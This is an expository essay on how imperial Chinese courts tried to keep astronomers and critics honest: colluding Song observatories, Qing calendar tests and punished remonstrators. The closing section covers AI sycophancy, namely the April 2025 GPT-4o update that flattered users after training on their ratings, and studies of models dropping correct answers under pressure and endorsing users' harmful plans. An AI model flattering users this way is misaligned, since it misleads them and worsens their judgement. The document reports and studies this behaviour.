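The Ming chronicles also suggest that astronomers, or the men who compiled their reports, could stop recording signs whose absence few people would notice. In 1524 Le Huo, an official in the bureau, reported that a gathering of the five planets was a bad omen. The Jiajing emperor banished him, although the planets were not visible at the time. The chronicles contain an average of 38 celestial events a year until about 1521, when that emperor's reign began, and seven a year afterwards. Liu and Ma found a large drop in every kind of event except eclipses and comets, which the emperor could see for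 himself.

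## Did a second bureau or a public test keep astronomers honest?

The Song dynasty (960–1279) kept two observatories and compared their reports every morning to catch astronomers who left things out. Shen Kuo, who took charge of the main astronomical bureau in 1072, found that the two staffs were agreeing on their reports in advance. He described the fraud in his *Dream Pool Essays*, written in retirement and available online in Chinese from Project Gutenberg as *夢溪筆談, Volume 07-10* (2005).

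### Two reports on one night

The main bureau, the Directorate of Astronomy, was outside the palace. The Astronomical Court, inside the palace, had the same equipment, including a water clock, an observing platform and a bronze armillary sphere (a set of nested rings for measuring positions in the sky). Every night its staff wrote down the positions of the heavenly bodies and any ominous signs, lucky signs or unusual clouds. They had to deliver this report before the gates of the imperial city opened. The Directorate's report arrived after that, and officials compared the two.

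The locked gates kept each staff from reading the other's report at night, much as Sennacherib supposedly kept his panels of diviners apart, but the staffs could still meet by day. According to Shen, they secretly agreed on what to write and then submitted matching reports. Instead of observing the sun, moon and planets, they copied the positions from a computed table. The practice was so old that everyone inside and outside the court knew about it and thought nothing of it. Shen investigated and six men lost their posts, but he writes that the abuse was soon as bad as ever.

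Shen had reason to think badly of these officials, since they had obstructed his plans for years. But he was writing for readers who remembered the period, so inventing six dismissals would have been foolish.

### Why the comparison failed

Suppose an astronomer counts watching all night and reporting honestly as a loss of 10, for the lost sleep and the risk of having to report something unwelcome. The penalty for being caught in a false report is 50. If the other office is honest and comparing the reports exposes him 40 per cent of the time, he expects to lose 20 by lying, so he watches and reports honestly. If the two offices have agreed to write the same thing, their reports match and only an outsider can expose him. If the chance of that is 2 per cent, he expects to lose only 1 by lying, so he copies the table instead of watching. In the reporting inequality, the second observatory raised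 q, the chance of exposure, and the agreement between the offices lowered it again.

Once one office was copying, honesty became risky for the other. If an observer reported a faint comet and his counterpart had written that nothing happened, their records would not have matched. By morning the comet was no longer visible, so officials could not easily tell which man had lied, and the honest observer would have been questioned along with the other.

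The tables also made it easy to agree. Two astronomers who copy from the same table will give the same position for Jupiter even if they have never met. Tables cannot predict comets or strange clouds, but for those the simplest report to agree on was that nothing had appeared.

Shen complained that the officials were only filling posts and drawing salaries. Like the worker on a fixed wage in Prendergast's model, they had little reason to investigate. Even if they were willing to report a comet, they could have missed it because they were asleep.

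Dismissing six men did not change any of this for their successors. Everyone already knew about the fraud, so the astronomers had little to fear unless a director decided to act, and Shen was soon too busy to keep watch. Until 1075 he spent much of his time travelling to inspect canals, military preparations and local governments, according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Shen Kua* (2008).

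An inspector could have caught the copying by checking the sky on the right night. In the mid-1060s Venus and Mars met in the constellation Zhen. Shen reports that eleven astronomical systems all got the date wrong, some by more than thirty days. Planetary positions copied from such a system would have been far enough off for an attentive person to notice. A surprise check by someone outside both offices would therefore have been more useful than another pair of matching reports from them.

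Copying also deprived the bureau of the observations it needed to correct its tables. Shen planned to have the moon and the five planets measured at dusk, midnight and dawn for five years. He expected this to yield about three years of usable records once cloudy nights were excluded. The bureau's officials had inherited their positions, and Shen claims that none of them understood the mathematics. They resented Wei Pu, a gifted commoner he had brought in, and repeatedly took legal action against him. Wei kept his position, but the records were never completed. *Why didn't Northern Song China produce a Kepler?* (Sun, 2013) compares Shen with Johannes Kepler, who found the laws of planetary motion by using another man's observations. Shen had no such observations, and his new system corrected only the worst errors in the planets' positions.

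### Astronomers who used different tables

Under the Mongol Yuan dynasty (1271–1368), the court had a Chinese astronomical bureau and, from 1271, a separate Muslim bureau for astronomers from Central and West Asia. *Ferdinand Verbiest and the 'Muslim astronomical system' of Wu Mingxuan, 1669* (Cullen and Jami, 2023) traces the Muslim astronomers' methods to the Greek astronomer Ptolemy. The Chinese bureau used a system dating from 1171. Because their systems differed, the two bureaus could not copy from the same table. Their staffs were curious about each other's work but seem to have trained almost entirely apart.

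This difference made agreement between their calculations more informative. Suppose each bureau is wrong about whether an eclipse will occur one time in five. If both use the same tables, they make the same mistakes, and their agreement adds no information. If their mistakes are independent, both are right 64 per cent of the time and both are wrong 4 per cent of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are wrong is 4 in 68, or about 6 per cent.

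By the early 1270s, the court could see from the Muslim astronomers' predictions that the Chinese system had built up obvious errors. In 1274 Cao Zhengui, head of the Chinese bureau's mathematical section, asked the government for permission to revise the system. After nine months without a reply, he wrote again, warning that the errors could harm important state business, and still got no answer. Qubilai Khan, the emperor, approved a reform only in 1276. The second bureau had helped reveal the problem, but neither its predictions nor Cao's warnings could make the government act.

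That was a comparison of calculations, and there is no similar evidence that the court checked one bureau's reports of portents against the other's. For much of this period, both bureaus also answered to the same office, the Palace Library. Observers who used different tables could still have agreed not to report a comet.

### Song eclipses and a trick with the moon

Astronomers could also test their calculations against the sky. A Chinese astronomical system was a set of rules and numbers for working out the calendar, eclipses and the positions of the planets. If a predicted eclipse did not appear, everyone waiting for it knew something was wrong.

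In the 1040s a man named Li used a lunar eclipse to get a hearing at court. His rank was too low for him to approach the court directly, so he first won access to the Prince of Jing by giving him a wooden figure that caught rats with one hand and killed them with the other. When the court astronomers predicted an eclipse of the moon at dusk, Li told the prince that he could prevent it by magic. No eclipse appeared that evening, and the amazed prince told the emperor, whose officials questioned Li. He admitted that he had no magic and had worked out that the official system was slightly wrong and the eclipse would happen while the moon was too low to see.

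Li was right about the eclipse, but he needed a mechanical rat-catcher and a false claim of magic to get anyone to listen to his arithmetic. The emperor sent him to the bureau, where he and its acting head shifted the eclipse limits by two hundredths of a day, about half an hour. The bureau made him a student.

His correction did not last. In 1068 the astronomers predicted a solar eclipse that did not appear, and the court demoted all the calendar officials. Their successor removed the half-hour, so the system now fitted the failure of 1068 but not the eclipse of the 1040s. After much argument, the court abandoned it and returned to an older system.

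Wei Pu found the cause in 1072. The old method treated the sun as moving at a steady speed, so it was wrong in one direction when the sun was moving quickly and in the other when it was moving slowly. No fixed correction could have worked for both. Astronomers had allowed for the sun's changing speed centuries earlier, but their successors had abandoned the idea. Each failed eclipse prediction had shown that the system was wrong but not why, and demoting the people in charge had not helped anyone find out.

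Critics attacked Shen and Wei's own system after its adoption in 1075. It moved the winter solstice by more than half a day, and they objected that nobody could see the moment when a season began. Shen's side answered with a gnomon, an upright post whose noon shadow shows how high the sun is. The start of winter and the start of spring are equally far from the solstice, so the noon shadows at those two times should be the same length. They matched only with the new solstice, and the critics gave in.

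Shen had a failure of his own in 1076, when a predicted lunar eclipse did not happen. He asked for more observations, this time from students at another observatory. The emperor agreed, but a political enemy had Shen impeached over a tax dispute the next year, and the project stopped.

### Verbiest and Wu Mingxuan

The best-recorded public tests took place at the court of the Qing dynasty, which had conquered China in 1644. Its first director of astronomy was a German Jesuit missionary, Johann Adam Schall von Bell. In *Revisiting the Calendar Case (1664-1669)*, Jami (2015) recounts how the regents who governed for the young Kangxi emperor tried Schall after Yang Guangxian accused him. The regents then made Yang director, although he repeatedly told them he lacked the technical knowledge. Yang relied on Wu Mingxuan, a Muslim astronomer whom Schall had driven from office.

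In December 1668 the emperor, now fourteen, questioned Yang, Wu and the three Jesuits still in Beijing. He asked for a test that would let anybody see whose methods were right. Ferdinand Verbiest, the astronomer among the Jesuits, offered to predict the length of a gnomon's noon shadow, for any gnomon and any day the court chose. Yang and Wu agreed this was fair, but the next day they admitted they could not make such a prediction.

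To predict the shadow's length, Verbiest had to know Beijing's latitude and the sun's distance from the celestial equator, the line in the sky above the earth's equator. Together these give the height of the noon sun, which is about 27 degrees in Beijing in late December, when a shadow is about twice as long as the post. The court tested him on three consecutive days and changed the post for the second test so he could not repeat his first answer. The main account comes from a fellow Jesuit who wanted to encourage the others, and is translated by Cullen (2023) in *The letter of Gabriel de Magalhães 2 January 1669*. Cullen notes that other sources do not contradict it where he could compare them.

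Predicting shadows did not prove that Verbiest could produce a calendar, so the emperor told him to look for mistakes in Wu's calendar. Verbiest found a great many, but the emperor's council replied that these matters were too "precise and subtle" for it to judge and proposed further tests. On 3 and 18 February 1669, twenty senior officials watched the sky to check both men's predictions. They examined the positions of Mars, Jupiter and the moon, and the start of two of the 24 periods into which the Chinese divided the year.

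The officials signed a report that Verbiest had been right and Wu wrong every time. They could judge the predictions without following the mathematics. For the sun's height, Verbiest marked his prediction on the instrument beforehand, and the officials only had to check whether the sun lined up with the mark.

The test of the two periods was less fair than it looked. The predictions that Cullen and Jami reproduce show why.

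| Start of period, 1669 | Verbiest | Wu | Wu compared with Verbiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establishment of Spring (tested) | 3 Feb, 09:38 | 4 Feb, 19:14 | 34 hours later |
| Rain Waters (tested) | 18 Feb, 05:47 | 20 Feb, 00:29 | 43 hours later |
| Spring equinox | 20 Mar, 07:00 | 22 Mar, 11:00 | 52 hours later |
| Winter solstice | 21 Dec, 12:45 | 21 Dec, 09:14 | 3.5 hours earlier |

Chinese custom divided the year into 24 periods of equal duration, and Wu's are all about 15 days and 5 hours long. The Jesuits had redefined them as equal stretches of the sun's path. The sun appears to move faster in winter, so Verbiest's periods last less than 15 days around midwinter and almost 16 around midsummer. The two schemes nearly agree at the solstices and are about two days apart near the equinoxes.

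On 18 February the observers found the noon sun 38 degrees and 38 minutes above the horizon, which put it 11 degrees and 27 minutes south of the celestial equator, two minutes from Verbiest's figure. This was good evidence that the sun had reached the point he called Rain Waters, but poor evidence against Wu, who had used the same name for something different. Cullen and Jami can reproduce Wu's dates exactly with simple calculations from the traditional system, so he had not just made careless mistakes. Verbiest also suggests in his later writings that he had helped to choose the tests.

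Wu had less excuse for his errors on the moon and planets, and for failing to predict a shadow after agreeing to try. The tests probably identified the better astronomer, but they also show that a contestant gains a lot if the judges accept his definition of the right answer. The council recommended putting Verbiest in charge of the next year's calendar and having Wu investigated.

### The price of being wrong

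Wu had already come close to being executed for a wrong prediction. In 1657 the court condemned him to death after he lost a dispute with Schall, partly about when Mercury would appear. He was spared when the emperor declared a general amnesty because the empress dowager had recovered from smallpox. Korea's court reportedly had an astronomer flogged in 1422 for mistiming an eclipse. By contrast, the Han emperor forgave Wang Li when an eclipse came later than predicted in 193.

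A heavy penalty for mistakes makes astronomers careful, but it can also make them keep a useful correction to themselves. Suppose the official tables get 20 eclipses in 100 wrong, and one astronomer has a correction that would reduce this to 10. His penalty is 10 points if the official tables fail, because the whole bureau shares the blame, but 50 if his own correction fails, because the court punishes him alone. His expected penalty per eclipse is 2 points if he keeps the old tables and 5 if he offers the better ones, so he says nothing.

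He may also avoid making predictions that anyone can check. The Yuan bureau's diviners were supposed to produce a yearly weather forecast but had stopped, most likely because they had no reliable method. New rules in 1275 threatened to punish them if they did not start again. A frightened diviner could have obeyed with a vague forecast, such as rain at some point in the summer.

The Qing court also punished "errors" that no observation could confirm or refute. In 1665 it sentenced Schall and several Chinese colleagues to death, chiefly for choosing an unlucky hour for the funeral of the previous emperor's infant son. Their accusers claimed that this had caused that emperor's death. The court reduced Schall's sentence to house arrest but executed several of the Chinese astronomers.

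### Good calculators and honest reporters

Nobody at the Qing court minded how long a shadow was, so Verbiest risked nothing by giving the true length. His success was good evidence that he could calculate, but it revealed almost nothing about whether he would tell the emperor something unwelcome. In the reporting inequality, M was close to zero for every question in the trials.

The Yuan bureau's examinations had the same gap. Students of mathematical astronomy had to calculate the solar eclipses of 1180–1185. Those who watched for omens had to draw constellations from memory, but they were not asked to interpret an omen, the task most likely to get an astronomer into trouble. Cao Zhengui, who had warned the government about its faulty system, also cast horoscopes for a powerful minister, Ahmad. After Ahmad's murder in 1282 exposed his corruption, the court accused Cao of encouraging Ahmad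 to be disloyal and had Cao flayed.

Better calculation can make dishonest reporting safer. The Song officials who copied planetary positions from tables instead of observing them ran some risk of being caught because the tables were poor. If the tables had been accurate, the copied positions would have matched the sky, and a surprise inspection would have found nothing wrong with them. Only something the tables could not predict would have exposed the officials.

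News of a failure could also reach the emperor because an official feared being blamed for hiding it. Yang had spent three years and a good deal of public money trying to detect the seasons with buried pitch pipes, which were supposed to respond to vapours from the earth. They never did. According to the Jesuit letter translated by Cullen, Yang fell ill in the autumn of 1668. This frightened Mahu, the Manchu official who directed the bureau with him, because the emperor might blame Mahu for having kept quiet if Yang died. Mahu therefore made Yang write a statement to the emperor admitting that the vapours had not appeared and explaining that the method had been lost for 1,200 years.

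Mahu had known about the failure all along, and he reported it when silence became more dangerous for him. The emperor had called earlier that year for astronomical experts to come to the capital, but Yang also did not tell him that three Jesuits, one of them an expert astronomer, were already living there under house arrest. The Jesuits believed that high officials had secretly told the emperor about them, but they did not know for certain who.

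## Were officials who brought the emperor bad news protected?

Because silence had become too dangerous, Mahu let the emperor hear that the pitch pipes had failed. A ruler could also get bad news by making it safer to tell, which lowers M in the reporting inequality. Chinese emperors invited criticism after eclipses, employed officials whose job was to object, and had their astronomers report in secret. These arrangements protected some critics, but only as long as the emperor, or whoever controlled access to him, wanted them to.

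### Emperor Wen asks for his faults

A solar eclipse occurred in 178 BC, less than two years after Emperor Wen of the Former Han took the throne. The annals of his reign in Sima Qian's history preserve the edict he issued in response. He took the blame for the eclipse, saying that order in the empire depended on him alone. He told everyone who received the edict to report his faults and anything he had failed to notice, and to recommend upright men who would speak frankly. In the same edict he cut spending, disbanded the army of one of his generals and gave spare horses from his stables to the relay stations.

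The edict probably reached officials first, and they chose which outsiders to recommend, so a farmer with a complaint had little chance of being heard. Anyone who answered at once also risked prosecution, because "slander" and "monstrous speech" were still crimes. Emperor Wen abolished both offenses several months later. He explained that the law kept his ministers from saying all they thought, so he could not learn of his mistakes. He also told officials to stop prosecuting ignorant commoners who cursed him. The repeal did more for critics than the invitation had, because their enemies could no longer charge them with these crimes.

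The annals do not list any replies. But an undated essay to Emperor Wen by Jia Shan, who had once served a marquis as a horseman, describes what became of some of the upright men. It appears in the Chinese Text Project's *jia zou mei lu zhuan*, a chapter of the *History of the Former Han*. According to Jia, people everywhere had been delighted when the emperor called for such men, but he had since made the best of them his attendants and was taking them hunting, sometimes two or three times a day. Jia thought they should not go hunting with him at all. They might find it harder to criticise the emperor once they were his friends, even though he had not threatened them.

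Jia also compared a ruler's power to a thunderbolt. He argued that even if a ruler asks for criticism, listens kindly and promotes the critic, men will still be too frightened to tell him everything. As a warning, he cited the First Emperor of Qin, the dynasty before the Han, who had killed his frank advisors. Flatterers told him that he surpassed the ancient sages, and nobody dared tell him that his empire was already collapsing.

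Jia later objected when Emperor Wen let private individuals cast coins, and he defended a disgraced prince. The court demanded an explanation from him, but the emperor never punished him. According to the historian, the emperor wanted to encourage others to speak.

### Criticism by appointment

Later emperors repeated the invitation. Morgan counts 20 invitations between AD 23 and 618, many of which allowed anonymous letters and promised that "nothing is off limits". He also counts 15 decrees in which an emperor blamed his own lack of virtue, and 14 orders to recommend worthy men. The histories record about 230 solar eclipses in the same period, so emperors invited criticism after fewer than one in ten.

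Anonymity protects a critic better than a promise of safety does, because an emperor cannot punish someone he cannot identify. But if only three men know that a general has lost a battle, leaving a letter about it unsigned does little to hide who wrote it.

Morgan regards these responses as ritual, and thinks eclipses gave the emperor a regular occasion to show humility and listen. This helped officials, because a letter criticising the government might have looked like an attack at any other time, but after an invitation it was what the emperor had asked for.

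The wish to keep that occasion may explain a strange argument by Li Chunfeng, who directed the Tang dynasty's astronomers in the seventh century. Sceptics asked how an eclipse could be a warning if astronomers could predict it. Li replied that a gust of wind spills a full cup of wine but leaves the grease on a plate, and that an eclipse likewise makes a bad ruler behave worse but does a good one no harm. Morgan found almost no sign that Li used this theory to interpret actual eclipses, and suspects that he was really defending the ritual.

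The emperor could also prepare his apology in advance when an eclipse was predictable. A minister who learned of a famine in spring could not wait until the next eclipse to report it.

### A duty to object

To remonstrate is to tell a superior that he is wrong and urge him to change. Confucian scholars considered it part of a minister's loyalty. Jia Shan wrote that at the ancient courts historians recorded the king's faults and musicians recited warnings to him, and that even merchants discussed his mistakes in the market.

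Later dynasties made this duty a formal job. The Tang court (618–907) employed remonstrance officials, some with the title "Reminder", to point out the emperor's errors, while a separate office, the Censorate, investigated other officials. A remonstrance official who kept quiet was failing at his work, which raised C, the penalty for silence. His criticism was also less shocking because everyone expected it, which lowered M. But the emperor appointed him and could demote him, so he might find it safer to criticise a minister instead, as officials who used portents often did.

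### Xiang Kai's two memorials

Xiang Kai held no office when he arrived at Luoyang, the Later Han capital, in AD 166. He was a scholar and expert in astrology from what is now Shandong. De Crespigny (1976) translates Xiang's two memorials to Emperor Huan in *Portents of Protest in the Later Han Dynasty*.

The emperor had seized power from Liang Ji in 159 with the help of the palace eunuchs, and had favoured them ever since. Officials who hated the eunuchs had begun to attack them and their friends. Two governors had ignored imperial amnesties to do so. Cheng Jin executed a merchant whom the eunuchs protected and killed more than two hundred of the merchant's relatives and retainers, and Liu Zhi executed a eunuch. Both governors were now under sentence of death, and Xiang wanted the emperor to spare them.

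Xiang wrote that Mars had entered a group of stars that stood for the imperial court and that Venus had passed through the Heart constellation. He said these signs threatened the emperor and meant that he would have no heir. Jupiter, which "loves life and hates death", had lingered among the same court stars, and Xiang concluded that the government was executing too many people. Bamboo and cypress had withered by the city walls, which his teachers had taught him meant that the emperor would suffer the same fate within three years. He also mentioned hail and a dead dragon, and he noted that an ancient king had ten sons with one wife, while Emperor Huan had thousands of palace women and none was pregnant.

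Nobody acted on this, so about ten days later he wrote again. He asked the emperor to cancel the governors' punishments and suggested that Heaven was denying the emperor a son because of his love of eunuchs. He also asked how the emperor could expect blessings from the Buddha, whose followers gave up desire and killing, when the emperor had given up neither.

Some of Xiang's astrology was poor. De Crespigny points out that Jupiter appears to move backwards every year, which should not have surprised a trained astronomer. Xiang chose signs to support a policy, and he wrote of the governors' killings as if they were simply what the people wanted.

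The imperial secretariat questioned Xiang. Its officials knew what the eunuchs expected, and they had a good answer to his point about heirs, since Emperor Wen had shared his carriage with a eunuch and still had plenty of descendants. They accused Xiang of misrepresenting the stars, and the investigators urged the emperor to execute him. Emperor Huan thought Xiang's language far too blunt but spared him because he had relied throughout on signs from Heaven. The emperor sentenced him to two years of convict labour, one of the lightest penalties in Han law.

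Xiang's portents seem to have partly protected him, since he could present his criticism as Heaven's and the emperor took religion seriously. Omens were less useful against a minister who feared losing his position. They had not protected the astronomer Chen Yuan, who died in prison after the eclipse of 158. De Crespigny, who calls him Chen Shou, adds that a eunuch had encouraged him to report the eclipse as a warning to the minister Liang Ji.

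Xiang's memorials did not save the governors, whom the court executed at the end of the year. The three highest ministers had already pleaded for the governors and received a reprimand, and Xiang predicted that because of such punishments loyal men "will now be reluctant to open their mouths". Earlier in the reign the emperor had killed Li Yun for a frank memorial, along with Du Zhong, who had spoken up for him.

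Suppose a critic would lose 40 units if the emperor punished him for speaking, and expects to lose 5 if he hides what he knows. He speaks only if he thinks the chance of punishment is below 5 ÷ 40, or 12.5 per cent. The critic might estimate that chance from how the emperor treated ten earlier critics, whatever the emperor promises. If the emperor punished one of them, he estimates 10 per cent and speaks, but if the emperor punished two, he estimates 20 per cent and keeps quiet.

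The number of portents nevertheless rose. De Crespigny counts 57 bad ones in the thirteen years to 159, for most of which Liang Ji dominated the government, and 60 in the next eight years. He takes the increase, from 4.4 to 7.5 a year, as a measure of how unhappy officials were. The lower figure is harder to interpret because officials may have been afraid to report portents, though De Crespigny thinks they had come to accept Liang Ji's family. A popular ruler may also receive fewer reports. Dubs believed that some partial eclipses went unrecorded under the popular Emperor Wen, but Pankenier, who quotes this claim, does not accept it.

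Emperor Huan died within two years of the memorials and left no son. His successor decided that Xiang had been right, and a senior minister recommended Xiang for office, but Xiang declined.

### Reports under seal

Xiang had told the emperor in front of his officials that Heaven was angry with him. A secret report spares the ruler this public embarrassment, so he has less reason to punish the sender.

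In 840 the Tang court ordered its astronomers to stop mixing with other officials and with ordinary people. According to the *Old History of the Tang*, the court had heard that they often did so, although omens were supposed to be secret, and it told the Censorate to watch them. The rule would have made it harder for a politician to prompt an astronomer, as the eunuch had prompted Chen. But it also made it harder for anyone outside the bureau to find out what an astronomer had left out.

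Secrecy can therefore make astronomers less likely to report a bad sign, even though it makes reporting safer. Suppose an astronomer expects to lose 10 by reporting openly, and the penalty for hiding a sign is 50. If outsiders can check his work, he has a 30 per cent chance of being caught, so he expects to lose 15 by hiding the sign and reports it. Under the secrecy rule, he expects to lose only 4 by reporting, but the chance of being caught falls to 5 per cent. He now expects to lose 2.5 by hiding the sign, so he hides it.

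Japan's court, which borrowed many Tang institutions, handled omens more carefully. Under its eighth-century law code, the Bureau of Yin and Yang reported strange signs to the emperor under seal, in what were called *tenmon missō*, or "secret astronomical reports". The students who watched the sky were not allowed to tell others what they had seen or to read the omen books. A student who did not know what a sign meant had less reason to leave it out. Every quarter the bureau also sent its observations, without the interpretations, to the ministry that kept material for the official history. If officials followed these rules, a record of the sighting would survive even if the emperor suppressed the warning.

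In China it was easier to suppress bad news, as Emperor Ming of the Southern Qi did when he locked his reports away. Secrecy also kept news from people who might have judged it better. Europeans had awaited the gathering of the planets in 1524 for years, and many were anxious about it. *The Planetary Portent of 1524* contrasts this with China, where knowledge of the event stayed inside the imperial court. When the Jiajing emperor banished Le Huo for reporting it, few people outside the court could have known there was anything to object to.

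### Who could withdraw the protection?

Sealing a letter protected its writer only if the people around the ruler kept it secret. In 178 Emperor Ling, Huan's successor, asked the scholar Cai Yong to explain a series of portents and told him to answer in confidence. Cai named several of the emperor's favourites. According to the *History of the Later Han*, the emperor sighed as he read the letter, then left the room, and a eunuch secretly read it and told the others what it said. Cai's enemies had him arrested on other charges. The court sentenced him to death, then reduced the sentence to exile.

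The emperor had asked for Cai's opinion and seems to have been moved by it, but he did not protect Cai. Yang Yuan, an astronomer in the Ming bureau, fared even worse. In 1506 he reportedly used portents to warn the young Zhengde emperor about Liu Jin, a eunuch who was taking over the government. According to the official Ming history, Liu had him flogged under a forged imperial order. When Yang persisted, Liu asked what sort of official he was to play the loyal minister, and Yang answered that officials differed in rank but not in loyalty. Liu had him flogged again and sent to the frontier, and he died of his wounds on the way. Only the emperor could have protected Yang, and Liu was already giving orders in the emperor's name.

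Even legal protection did not outlast the rulers who supported it. A century after Emperor Wen abolished the crime of monstrous speech, the scholar Sui Hong heard that a great stone had stood up by itself and a dead willow had come back to life. He concluded that a commoner was about to become emperor, and he urged the reigning emperor to find a worthy man and abdicate. The regent, Huo Guang, had Sui executed for monstrous speech in 78 BC. Four years later Huo enthroned a prince who had grown up among commoners, and the new emperor gave Sui's son a post at court.

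## How and why do AI systems tell users what they want to hear?

Cai Yong and Yang Yuan would both have been safer if they had written something pleasant. No user can exile an AI system or have it flogged, yet language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often give in to people who are wrong and reassure people who have behaved badly. Researchers measured both behaviors many times in 2025 and 2026 but still disagree about the causes.

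Agreeing with users is not a fault in itself, since they are often right. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) call an answer sycophantic only if the user has given a cue, such as a belief or a hope for praise, the answer shifts towards that cue, and the shift makes the answer less truthful, less critical or less complete. By this test, a model can comfort an upset user or change its answer in response to good evidence without being sycophantic. Many experiments measure only whether the answer shifted, without assessing whether it should have.

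### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users were then talking to. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

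OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In reinforcement learning, one of the later stages of training, the model writes several answers to a prompt and an automated process scores them. Training then makes the model more likely to write high-scoring answers. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

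OpenAI's standard tests before the launch looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so it trusted the users' judgment over the testers'. But the model was flattering those users, so their approval could not reveal the fault. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's written rules for its models already had a whole section against sycophancy. Without a test, OpenAI could not tell whether the model was following those rules.

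### Giving way on facts

Researchers usually test a model's firmness by asking it a factual question and then disputing its answer. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models this way on about 3,200 multiple-choice questions about medicine, economics and business. The model first chose from four options, one of which was correct. The researchers then suggested a fifth option, which was always wrong, and asked whether the model would switch.

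They also measured how certain the model had been by asking each question 100 times (50 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on a smaller set of questions) and counting how often it chose each option. They called the model certain if it chose the same option every time. The table gives the share of questions on which two of the models switched to the wrong suggestion.

| Questions | GPT-5.4, certain | GPT-5.4, uncertain | Llama 3.3 70B, certain | Llama 3.3 70B, uncertain |
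|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 16.6% | 18.1% | 24.9% | 48.2% |
| Medical treatment | 9.8% | 16.3% | 24.3% | 54.5% |
| Economics | 5.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| Business | 13.9% | 29.9% | 10.0% | 53.6% |

Both models gave way more often when they were uncertain, and for Llama, an open model from Meta, the difference was very large. Guo and colleagues therefore argue that earlier tests counted much ordinary doubt as sycophancy. A physician torn between two diagnoses has reason to listen to a colleague who suggests a third. But uncertainty cannot explain why, on about one diagnosis question in six, GPT-5.4 dropped an answer it had given 50 times out of 50. Guo and colleagues call this pure sycophancy and attribute it to training on human approval, although they did not compare models before and after that training.

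Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) offer another explanation in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* A useful model has to revise its answers when a prompt contains new information, such as a correction or a search result. They suggest that a model treats the user's opinion as one more piece of information and gives it too much weight. To test this, they added a false claim to factual questions that four recent models had answered correctly, and varied who the claim was attributed to. The models followed the claim much more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it was the user's own belief. They also followed it more often when the source was given a better accuracy record. When the user and a reliable source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

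The researchers then told the models either that the user would see the answer and could reply, or that only a private grader would see it. This made little difference, whereas a human flatterer would be expected to speak more freely once the king had left the room. The test has a weakness, however, because the researchers told the models in both versions that only factual correctness would affect their score. That removed one possible reward for flattery, and the questions were about facts, which leave less room for it. The user's opinion also had some influence of its own, since the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

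If sycophancy is partly a failure to weigh evidence, a model can get a low sycophancy score and still weigh evidence badly. In a further test, half the questions paired a correct suggestion with a question the model had first answered wrongly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for the company's Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted only 27 per cent of suggestions from a credible source, against 98 per cent for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 may be better at resisting users mainly because it resists suggestions from any source. Shapira and colleagues also found a tiny set of internal connections that supported sycophancy in smaller, open models. When they removed these connections, the models gave in to users less but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

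Anthropic's own measurements give a different impression of the same model. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but gives slightly more "wet blanket" answers, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Sonnet 5 can be an improvement on Sonnet 4.6 and still be easy to sway on a factual question. The extra wet-blanket answers resemble the false alarms that Sennacherib's threat could have produced, since a model that has learned not to flatter may find fault where there is none.

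### Reassuring people who are in the wrong

Many of the questions people ask chatbots have no textbook answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined advice about personal conduct and found that 11 models approved of what users had done, or planned to do, 49 per cent more often than human advisors did.

Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault. In each case, other members had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them. The Decoder describes one post by someone who had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable"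 and described the lack of bins as unfortunate. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of plans that involved lying, breaking the law or causing other harm, such as forging a former supervisor's signature by pasting it onto a document.

Cheng and colleagues next tested how such answers affect people, in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either an approving or a disapproving reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who had talked to the approving chatbot felt 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at up to 62 and 28 per cent. Participants also wrote letters to the other person. Of those who had received a disapproving reply,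 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received an approving one.

People preferred the advice that misled them. They rated the approving replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would come back. Many called it "objective" or "fair". A warmer or cooler tone did not change how much the replies affected their judgement. Telling people that a machine had written the reply made them trust it less, but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

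These experiments had no neutral group, because participants tended to read even a neutral reply as approval. They therefore compared approval only with disapproval, and do not show how much worse an approving chatbot is than no advice. Most of the results are also intentions that people reported straight after reading a reply. The models in the first part of the study included GPT-4o and others that developers have since replaced, so the 49 per cent figure may not hold for the newest ones. Users' preference for flattery is less likely to have changed, and it gives developers a commercial reason to be slow in removing flattery from their models.

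### Which part of training is to blame?

Most researchers have blamed sycophancy on training models to win human approval. In this stage, called preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and the training program makes the model more likely to write the kind they chose. If people choose flattery, the model learns to flatter, much as the worker in Prendergast's economic model learns to report his manager's opinion.

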